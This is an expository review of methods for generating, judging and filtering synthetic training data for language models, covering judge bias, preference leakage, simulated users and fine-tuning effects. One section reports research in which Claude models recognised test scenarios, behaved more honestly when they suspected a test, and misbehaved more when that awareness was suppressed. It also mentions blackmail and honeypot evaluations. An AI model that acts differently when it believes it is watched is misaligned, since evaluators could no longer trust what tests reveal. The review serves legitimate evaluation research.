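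Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check machine-made product labels. The panel outperformed every individual judge, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. A developer would do better to use one good judge from each of two or three families than one judge with ten prompts, and should still have people read some of the examples that every judge passed.

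### Length, format and tone

Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of confident and hedged answers, all equally good. If the judge accepts 90% of the confident ones and 60% of the hedged ones, confident answers make up 60% of the kept data. If the developer wants an assistant that admits uncertainty, the filter would work against that goal, and sampling more responses would not correct the imbalance. The theory predicts that the student would converge on the judge's view over many rounds.

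A small set of human ratings can reveal such a taste. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the judge's underlying score for a response as

Zₗ = βZₕ + γ·X,

where Zₕ is the score people would give and X lists measurable features such as length, sentiment and formatting. If the coefficient in γ for length is positive, the judge gives longer answers more credit than people do. Fitting the equation to human ratings gives an estimate of each coefficient and a corrected score. With six judges and two collections of prompts, the corrected scores agreed better with human ratings than the raw ones did.

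The correction brings the judge's judgements closer to those of the people who supplied the ratings, including any bias they have toward long or confident answers. It also covers only the features the developer thought to list. The ratings must include responses the judge rejected. In the example above, a reviewer who read only the kept answers would find them all good and could not tell that the judge had dropped 40% of the hedged ones.

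### Preference for a model's own text

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the measurements of self-preference most relevant to filtering. Its judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a rubric, much as a filter does. Pombal et al. measured how often each judge wrongly passed responses that failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by its average rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows the ratios for six of the twelve judges.

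| Judge | Checkable instructions | Programming tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Software could determine the correct verdict in the first two columns, so vague criteria cannot explain those results. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts. It must have wrongly passed at most 5% of other models' failures, since its error rate on its own failures cannot exceed 100%. For instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1. In the medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, several judges judged their own responses more harshly than other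 models' responses. Self-preference there was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, which is a bad sign for behavioural rubrics.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference arises because a judge that could not answer a question correctly often cannot tell which of two answers is right either, and may choose its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, of which 20 percentage points remained after the control.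 For a small Llama model, none of the apparent self-preference remained.

Pombal's group also controlled for difficulty by sorting the programming problems into four bands. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them. But these ratios compare failures by different models, and some failures are more convincing than others. Roytburg's control keeps the question the same, although the judges in that study were older models and chose between two answers. The evidence fits a real self-preference that is small in most models and large in a few.

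For a developer filtering data, the judge's uncertainty is a serious problem even if the judge has no self-preference. If the same model writes and judges the answers about the inherited sewing machine, it may make up the date 1957 and then lack the information to reject it. The judge will tend to fail on the same prompts as the generator. An unrelated judge will help if it has information the generator lacks.

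Awuni's group tested whether judges favoured related models by comparing the support a family's responses received from that family's judge with the support they received from the other three judges. No judge assessed its own text. Support from the family's own judge was higher for all four families, by 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing how one judge treated different families would have been misleading, because Qwen's judge would have looked very biased just because Qwen's responses were the best. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison and found smaller effects, at 3.8 points for Gemma, 2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, whose judge gave its own family less support than the other judges did.

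Judges probably favour text from related models partly because it is more familiar to them. In Awuni's data, judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from unrelated models. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the family effect, although the analysis can't show that predictability caused the preference. Pombal's group found that bias was less strongly linked to predictability than to response length or the judge's ability to recognise its own text.

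Hiding the generator's name from the judge is easy but removes little of the judge's bias towards its own output. In a test of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which judges assessed selections instead of generated prose, so there was no writing style to favour. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Names can therefore bias a judge, but with ordinary text most of the bias seems to come from the text itself.

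The effect of self-preference on a dataset depends on how many models generated the responses. If there were several, models related to the judge gain a larger share of the kept data, but if there was only one, self-preference makes the judge more lenient. The judge in the earlier examples kept 98% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. Suppose self-preference made it keep 7.5% of bad ones instead. For a prompt where half of the generator's responses are good, the share of bad responses in the kept data would rise from 5% to 7%. For a prompt where only one response in twenty is good, it would rise from 49% to 59%. A judge that favours predictable text may also keep the generator's most typical responses and drop unusual ones that are just as good.

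A judge unrelated to the generator should avoid the extra leniency, but switching is only worthwhile if the new judge is accurate. When Pombal's group combined judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. The improvement came mainly from including good judges, and less from mixing families.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that wrote a student model's training data, or a related model, later judges the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, they trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B as students. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students' answers on two sets of test questions.

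Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's data, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for models i and j is

½ [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ].

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 40% when the other generator is, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with Mistral as the student and 27.9% with Qwen. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students.

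Li's group distinguish three ways a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family. To test inheritance, the group trained a Mistral model on a judge's answers and used that model to generate data for a new student. The table gives the scores for Mistral students. In the two same-family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data, but other models from their families judged. The same-series row used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and the different-series row used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

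| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inheritance result matters most in practice, because a generator from a different company may have been trained on the judge's outputs without outsiders knowing. However, the measure records disagreement between two judges and includes no human verdict, so GPT-4o and Llama could score zero either because neither is biased or because they share the same preferences. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini.

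The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Style and format carried much of the signal. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias, but calibrating the judge on a held-out set reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

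These judges scored the finished students and did not filter the training data. The main experiment therefore shows that a student picks up features that models related to its generator score highly, but it does not directly measure the effect of filtering with a related judge. The closest test used direct preference optimisation on pairs of responses that the models chose between but did not write. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the models' own text. Selection alone can apparently pass on some of a judge's preferences, though far less than writing the responses does. Keep-or-drop filtering also passes on only the judge's choices, so its effect may be similarly small, but the two training methods differ too much to assume the same figure applies.

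The results apply more directly to how a developer tests the student. If the model that generated or filtered the training data also scores the final evaluation, the student will probably look better than it is. A held-out evaluation therefore needs new prompts and a judge that neither generated nor filtered that data.

### A hidden preference carried by scores

A judge can also pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 paper, Kim and Choi had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the student that had been given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, and the student never saw any text from the judge.

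Kim and Choi trained the student with reinforcement learning. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training made the lists that the judge scored above the group's average more likely. They repeated each run with a judge that preferred a different animal and compared the two students after 80 steps. They found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers shifted in only two settings.

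Kim and Choi made both judges' scores identical in two settings, and the transfer disappeared in both, so the difference in scores had caused the transfer. In twelve further settings, they gave the judge a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the judge's disposition in four of these settings and away from it in two.

There was no detectable transfer when the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own family. These judges' preferences still affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the student in the same direction. The experiments could have missed small effects, but the result is mildly reassuring for developers whose judge is much larger than the student or unrelated to it.

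Kim and Choi did not test filtering, but their equation for a single training step helps to compare the two. If B is the student's preference for one animal over another, the step changes it by approximately

η Σ A(c) k(c),

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the advantage of list c, and k(c) measures how much making c more likely also raises B. SFT on filtered data has the same form, with A(c) equal to 1 for a kept example and 0 for a dropped one. A hidden preference could therefore reach a student through a filter, but only through examples whose verdict it changes.

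In this experiment, the hidden preference accounted for at most a few per cent of the variation in scores. A preference that weak would change a pass-or-fail verdict only for responses close to the threshold. Transfer still occurred when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks, so it did not depend on exact scores, but a single cut-off discards most of the ranking too. Reinforcement learning also applied the judge's preference to fresh samples at each of 80 steps, while a filter usually applies it once. Transfer through a single round of filtering is possible in principle but likely to be weaker than what Kim and Choi measured. Best-of-n selection with fine-grained scores, repeated over several rounds, would be closer to their experiment.

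### A rubric that misses the fault

Bhushan's group filtered two sets of machine-written question-answer pairs about technical manuals. The data was for testing models, but the procedure was the same as for training data. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10, and the group kept only those rated 10. This removed 26% of the pairs for one manual and 32% for the other.

Human experts examined 50 pairs from each manual and rated 24 of the 100 as ill-formed, meaning the question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without the original passage. The filter removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%). If it performed equally well on both full sets, the share of ill-formed pairs would fall from 18% to about 7% for the first manual and from 30% to about 13% for the second.

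The filter must also have removed many sound pairs. Catching 71% of the ill-formed pairs would remove 13% of the first set and 21% of the second, well below what the filter actually removed. By this rough estimate, the judge discarded about one in six of the pairs that people would have accepted. The threshold was already at the top of the scale, so it could not be made stricter.

The rubric may be part of the problem. It covered accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, while the experts were looking for questions that made no sense on their own. A question about "the second method" can be accurate and clearly worded but useless to someone who hasn't seen the passage. A better judge might also have missed such a question, and a panel using the same rubric could have passed it unanimously. The judge in Anthropic's honeypot experiment had a similar gap because it checked only the assistant's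 actions.

Human review is the most direct way to find this kind of fault, provided that reviewers judge examples against the developer's aim. If they reapply the rubric, they will reproduce its omissions. They also need to see rejected examples, and more examples from hard prompts than a random sample would contain. A modest sample can expose common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of the kept examples have a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing none.

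A second judge can check far more examples than people can, and it is most useful when the developer has been adjusting the generator. Developers often revise the generator's instructions until more of its responses pass, and some revisions will raise the judge's acceptance rate without improving the responses. Suppose that after several revisions the first judge's acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 70%, while that of a judge from another model family, which the developer did not use during the revisions, has risen from 40% to 45%. Much of the apparent improvement is then probably specific to the first judge. The second judge loses its value as a check once the developer starts revising the instructions to raise its acceptance rate too. It should also have its own rubric, written from the original aim, because two judges with the same faulty rubric will tend to approve the same faulty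 examples.

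## Comparisons of generated prompts with human-written ones

If the training prompts share features that real messages lack, the student may tie the new behaviour to those features. A rubric that covers only the response won't reveal this.

Generated prompts can differ from real ones in wording, in the amount and order of context they give, and in whether the situation could plausibly arise. A set of prompts can also have an unrealistic mix of users and topics, even if each prompt seems realistic on its own.

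### Measuring each kind of difference

The usual test of wording is to ask people or a model which prompts are generated. If half the prompts are generated, the best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and human-written prompts. D is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, D is therefore at least 0.8. An accuracy of 50% is much weaker evidence about D, because the classifier may be poor. High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference, such as curly quotation marks, that has no effect on what the student learns.

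Researchers can measure context by recording which details of a task a user gives in each turn, though this doesn't show whether a real person would have known them. Plausibility is harder to measure because it mostly needs a reader's judgement, although software can check whether a system prompt mentions a tool that the model doesn't have. Readers may reject real events that seem strange and accept invented ones that seem ordinary.

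Spread is a property of the set. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, measured it in three ways. Dispersion is the average difference between two texts c and c′ drawn from the set,

δ = E[1 − max(0, cos(φ(c), φ(c′)))],

where φ turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A set of random sentences would score well on this. Coverage is the weighted share of human themes that also occur in the generated set, and a single example is enough to cover a theme. Alignment compares the proportions too, so it depends on having a suitable human set for reference.

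Training a model on generated text and testing it on human text measures the consequences directly, but only for the task in the test.

Checks on single prompts cannot detect an unrealistic distribution of prompts across a dataset. Suppose each of the 2,000 prompts in the invented uncertainty dataset reads exactly like a real message, but 600 of them concern an inherited object. A judge that reads one prompt at a time would pass them all.

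### The faults Anthropic found

Kutasov and colleagues' guidance to Claude for revising prompts covers system prompts as well as the chatty, over-explained user messages. Many of the system prompts began with "You are", and many claimed that the model had tools or information that were evidently missing. The responses then tended to reject the premise, so an example meant to teach ethical judgement could become an example about missing tools.

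The guidance suggests pasting the information into the user's message instead. The system prompt should then not claim that the model always has this information, because the same prompt must also suit conversations where nobody has pasted anything. For extreme roles, such as president of the United States, the guidance recommends openly asking the model to play a part. It treats a refusal as a sign that the scenario is too far-fetched.

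Anthropic banned overused names, such as Johnson and Sarah, from its generated documents. Either name is plausible in a single document, and the lack of variety is apparent only when hundreds of documents use the same few names.

Some of the guidance's aims conflict. Messages should be short and give little background, but they should also put the model in a difficult position and give it enough information to understand the situation. In the finished power-grid example, the architect gives no name or greeting, but the message is still over 200 words long, in four orderly paragraphs. One example can't show how well the revision worked in general, but greetings are easier to remove than background that the scenario needs.

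### Expert-written and generated instructions

Anthropic's list gives no frequencies, but Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, measured some of the same differences in Russian. Experts wrote 2,100 instructions for the POLLUX benchmark. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini generated 78,000 more from the same classification of tasks, and the researchers cut these to 26,000 by removing near-duplicates and text with too much foreign wording.

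The two sets have almost the same average length, 103 words for the experts and 105 for the models, but the averages for individual tasks are very different.

| Task | Experts, words | Generated, words |
|---|---|---|
| Write a literary text | 11 | 117 |
| Make a plan for a text | 22 | 151 |
| Give advice | 25 | 85 |
| Summarise a text | 446 | 118 |
| Answer questions about a text | 445 | 75 |

The experts used one line to ask for a story but included the full document when they asked for a summary. The models wrote prompts of medium length for both tasks, perhaps because they had to invent any document they included. A developer who checked only the overall average length would have missed this difference.

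A spelling-correction model also changed fewer words in the generated instructions (1.1%) than in the experts' (2.8%), although editors had already checked the experts' spelling. Martynov's group describes the generated wording as formal and "examination-style", and the experts' as more conversational. When the group plotted embeddings of the instructions, the experts' often formed a separate cluster.

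The paper's overall figure for diversity is harder to use. The paper reports that removing near-duplicates increased diversity, but the average cosine distance fell from 0.380 to 0.349, which would mean that diversity decreased. The figure may be a similarity instead. If so, the filtered set was more varied than the experts' set (0.374), which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the generated instructions were less diverse.

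The experts' instructions also differ from ordinary chatbot messages. The group based its list of tasks on real use by clustering 181,000 Russian prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But the experts wrote from scratch without consulting any sources, and even the shorter instructions took them two hours each on average. Few people spend that long on a message to a chatbot, so generated prompts may be further from everyday use than this comparison suggests.

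### Simulated and real users in conversation

In a conversation, a user can also reveal information gradually, lose patience or change direction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The table compares the people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

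| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also gave more detail at once. In the paper's example, a person asks for help with a return "under Sarah", while the simulated customer gives the full name Sarah Johnson, an email address, an order number and a date.

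The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the agent never has to cope with missing information or irritation. Training prompts with the same fault would give a student model little practice in noticing missing information, which is what the uncertainty dataset should teach.

The people in this study were paid to play a part, and most of them were English speakers in the United States. Someone with their own money at stake might well be ruder. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar comparison that included participants in different countries. Simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of their turns, so there is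 no single human rate for a generator to match. The simulated users wrote about as many words per turn as people did. That is compatible with the shortage of short turns in Zhou's study, because turn lengths can have the same average but vary by different amounts.

Other comparisons found similar differences. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users were more polite and hedged more, while real users' vocabulary centred on deliveries and problems after a purchase. *TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated customers seemed non-human. For Gemini and Doubao models, a lack of typos, fillers and other imperfections was a reason in 94–99% of cases, and overly neat structure was a reason in 41–51%. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) also found substantial differences between simulated and human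 group discussions, although most of its human examples were government meetings and debates.

More capable models are not reliably better at imitating users. Zhou's group combined its measures into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. Four smaller models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of these four sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

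Training a user simulator on real conversations can stop it from giving every detail of its task at the start, but can also make it leave some details out. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people repeated 38.8% of the details of their tasks during the conversation. Two fine-tuned simulators showed both effects, and by the end had mentioned only 80% and 68% of what the task required. A newer model, UserLM-2.0, mentioned 90%, in a more natural order, but was still much wordier than real users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers who train assistants on simulated conversations still generally have an ordinary model play the user.

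### Variety within a set and across models

Tripto's group collected human comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, before language models could have written many of them. It then generated comments on the same videos with 35 models from nine companies. Human comments were the most varied in meaning, wording and tone, and comments from a single model were the least varied. Changing sampling settings such as temperature made almost no difference.

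Two other changes did increase variety. Asking for comments on particular aspects of a video made the topics and wording more varied. Combining several models did more for variety of tone and attitude, but the mix of tones was less like the human one. Adding models helped a lot at first and then very little. Models from the same company resembled each other more than models from different companies did.

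Set size also mattered. In small sets, the better generated comments were at least as varied as human ones, but they fell behind as the sets grew. People who rated sets of ten comments judged the best generated sets nearly as diverse as the human ones. A developer who reads ten prompts from a dataset of ten thousand could easily overestimate its diversity in the same way.

Using several generators may not solve this, because different models may have similar habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to a large group of models and found that models from different families often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. A request to write a realistic user message is also open-ended. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the work to 23 models and 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, answers from one model had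 an average similarity of 0.857, and answers from different models 0.750. Switching models therefore adds more variety than sampling one model again. People's answers varied more than a single model's, and the difference was statistically reliable in 271 of 299 combinations of model and language. However, this comparison favours the people because it sets one model against about three of them.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the original finding. The 2025 paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, but any two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other more than that. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still exceeded 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the similarity isn't all an artefact of the baseline.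 The rebuttal also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. This matters more to someone generating data than whether "hivemind" is justified, because prompts are the easiest part of a pipeline to change.

### Models that recognise artificial scenarios

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test in which a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then reversed it as soon as Claude offered a more nuanced view. Claude replied, "This isn't how people actually change their minds", and said it thought the user was testing it. Refusals or comments of this kind appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, especially where the scenario was deliberately unusual.

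The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When asked whether a scenario was a test or real use, the model did no better than earlier models. Much of the increase may therefore come from the model mentioning its suspicions more often, and less from it recognising tests better.

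Recognising tests seems to have affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour to some extent. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, misbehaviour rose moderately but stayed below the rates of earlier Claude models.

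Anthropic suspects that training contributed to Sonnet 4.5's comments about testing, because the company had expanded its safety training to cover behaviour broadly similar to that in some of the tests. Such comments also appeared during training, mostly in high-stakes agent scenarios. Part of what Sonnet 4.5 learned from training on generated honeypots may have been how to recognise them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 offers a partial check on this explanation. Anthropic removed all honeypot-like prompts from the model's training and relied on data such as requests from users who face dilemmas. An early version mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose during training to about Sonnet 4.5's level, so prompts that look like tests are evidently not the only source of the habit. Anthropic hypothesises that it had taught the model to consider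 why a user might be asking something, and a test is one possible reason.

However, the habit may have mattered less in Opus 4.5. Suppressing the representations of being tested increased misbehaviour only slightly and in a few settings. In the audits, suppressing random representations had a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic judges that the influence on behaviour was noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two sets of experiments used different methods and tests. The two models also differ in many ways besides their honeypot data.

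In another experiment, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue the user's side of transcripts from the blackmail tests and similar tests. The simulated user sometimes said that this was a test, and in rare cases wrote instructions for grading the transcript. The model also wrote grading instructions when it continued transcripts from training exercises about users' well-being. So it had associated some of its training prompts with being graded, even when they were ordinary personal conversations.

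### Unrealistic data that still works

Training data can improve behaviour without resembling real use. In Kutasov's experiments, openly fictional stories reduced misbehaviour, and leaving out the step that made prompts more realistic had little effect on the results.

Martynov and colleagues trained judge models entirely on examination-style instructions, using DeepSeek-R1's verdicts as labels. They then tested the judges on instructions written by experts, covering task types absent from the training data. The larger judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1. They did not train a judge on human instructions for comparison, but such a judge would have had little room to do better with the same labels.

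Tripto and colleagues compared training on human-written comments with training on generated ones, using a small model that classifies comments by emotion. When tested on human comments, the classifier had a macro F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.64 after training on human comments and 0.63 after training on comments generated by single models. The single-model comments were the least varied in the study, so low variety did almost no harm here.

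Both experiments train a model to label or score input text. In behavioural fine-tuning, the student has to detect without being told that a behaviour applies, and it probably relies more on incidental features of the prompt. The stories are different again because they don't need to pass for messages from users.

The difficult-advice data is the best evidence against worrying about realism, because its prompts were long and tidy and the training worked anyway. But the honeypot tests and Anthropic's automated audit also used invented scenarios, so they don't show how the student would answer real users.

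A developer can measure this by testing the model on both generated and real prompts, before and after training. Suppose the uncertainty training raises the rate of admitting ignorance from 20% to 90% on held-out generated prompts, but only from 20% to 50% on real questions of similar difficulty. Over half the improvement on generated prompts would then depend on something real messages lack.

### Possible remedies

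One remedy is to start from real conversations. Tripto's group found its aspects by clustering human comments, and comments generated from these aspects were closer to the human ones, though a gap remained. For newer videos, a model proposed the aspects from a description of the video, without seeing any human comments, and the gap was about the same size. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dividing a large request into specific ones, as Anthropic's fan-out does. Starting from real conversations would still have an advantage where a model can't guess what people ask about.

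A developer can also train a model on real conversations to play the user. *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,500 encounters between police and civilians from online videos, removed identifying details from the transcripts, and trained small models to play the civilian. A model with 3 billion parameters outperformed Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role. The poor scores of the fine-tuned simulators in Zhou's study suggest that such a model needs training data from the setting where it will be used. Real data is also biased by how it is selected. People chose to post these encounters, and the filter kept only those with enough conflict, so routine traffic stops are presumably rare.

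Realism judges remove the most obvious faults. During the audits of Sonnet 4.5, a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.1 read each message before the tested model saw it and could reject it as unrealistic. This reduced measured awareness of being tested by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. Anthropic told the judge to allow any hints the scenario required, because a stricter judge would have rejected the strangest situations, which were often the ones the auditors wanted to test. Using a strict judge to filter training prompts would cause the same problem.

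Telling the generator to be more realistic has had mixed results. In *Lost in Simulation*, instructions to limit politeness partly corrected the mismatch between simulated and real users. Zhou's group turned all of its findings into instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested them on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Lists of banned words and names carry a similar risk. When Kim and Choi banned the character that a biased generator overused, another often took its place.

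In the emotion experiment, combining human and generated comments gave the best score, 0.66. Most of the gain came from recognising fear, where the score rose from 0.46 with human comments alone to 0.61, while the scores for anger and disgust didn't change. The generated examples apparently helped by adding to a category that was rare in the human data. In a behavioural dataset, real messages would often be the supplement instead, with a few added to correct the style of many generated examples. The emotion result gives little indication of how many real messages that would take.

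Real messages are also the best test material, but the same messages cannot be used for both training and testing. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a different set to evaluate it. A developer with only 300 real messages would probably do better to keep them all for evaluation. They might change the student very little if mixed with tens of thousands of generated prompts, but the developer could use them to test whether the training carries over to real users.

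## Comparisons of responses from other sources with the model's own

A response can meet every criterion in a rubric even if the student model would almost never have written it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, SFT on such responses often damaged abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. In some cases, though, responses from other sources taught the target behaviour better than the student's own did.

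### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the average log-probability that the untrained student gives each token of a response,

(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens. Values closer to zero mean a likelier response.

Suppose two 60-token responses to the question about the inherited sewing machine both state that the date is unknown, suggest the maker's records, and get full marks from the judge. The student gives the first an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, or about 61%, and the second an average of −2.0, or about 14%. The totals are −30 and −120, so the student is e⁹⁰ (about 10³⁹) times as likely to produce the first response as the second. The difference may come from only a few tokens. If 50 tokens of the second response average −0.5, the other ten average −9.5, or less than 0.01% per token. Those ten might begin a heading, a numbered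 list and a closing wish of good luck, none of which the student normally produces.

A low average can also mean that many different continuations were reasonable, so it needs to be compared with the average for the student's own responses to the same prompts.

The KL divergence, used earlier to measure how far a filter shifts a dataset, can also compare a generator P with the student Q. D(P‖Q) averages log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x) over responses sampled from P, so the order matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT corresponds to minimising the divergence with samples from the target distribution, and reinforcement learning to minimising it with samples from the model being trained. Researchers also use KL to measure how far training has moved a student from its starting point.

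When a pass-or-fail judge filters the student's own responses, the divergence of the kept responses from the student is −log A(x), where A(x) is the acceptance rate on prompt x. At an acceptance rate of 40%, this is 0.92 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no other distribution made up entirely of passing responses is closer to the student.

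### How an unlikely response changes other behaviour

At each position, the student gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One step of SFT raises the score of the token in the training data in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The scores therefore change little if the student already gives the training token a probability of 95%, but if it gives 95% to some other token, the step lowers that token's score a lot.

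SFT treats all tokens alike, so it trains the student on the heading in the second response as much as on the admission of ignorance. The weights that determine how the student opens this answer also affect how it opens answers about recipes or tax. Training it to open this answer differently from usual can therefore change its style on other subjects.

Over a whole dataset, these pushes may cancel or accumulate. For unfiltered responses from the student itself, the average push is zero:

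Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

When a model trains on its own unfiltered responses, the updates from different examples cancel out on average. Filtering leaves only the part of the update that is correlated with the judge's verdict. When the responses come from another model, every habit that differs from the trained model's own adds a consistent update towards that habit. The cancellation is exact only at the first training step, because a stored dataset stays the same while the model changes.

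Earlier abilities can suffer in the same way, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces it to "confident conflicts", tokens where the student confidently predicted something else. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting in a pilot study. This remedy has a drawback for behavioural fine-tuning, because some conflicts occur where the training is meant to change the student's behaviour. For example, a student that confidently invents dates will have a confident conflict where the training response says that the date is unknown.

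### SFT and reinforcement learning compared

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right answer. GPT-4o wrote the science responses. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same prompts, but Qwen wrote the responses and received a reward for each correct one.

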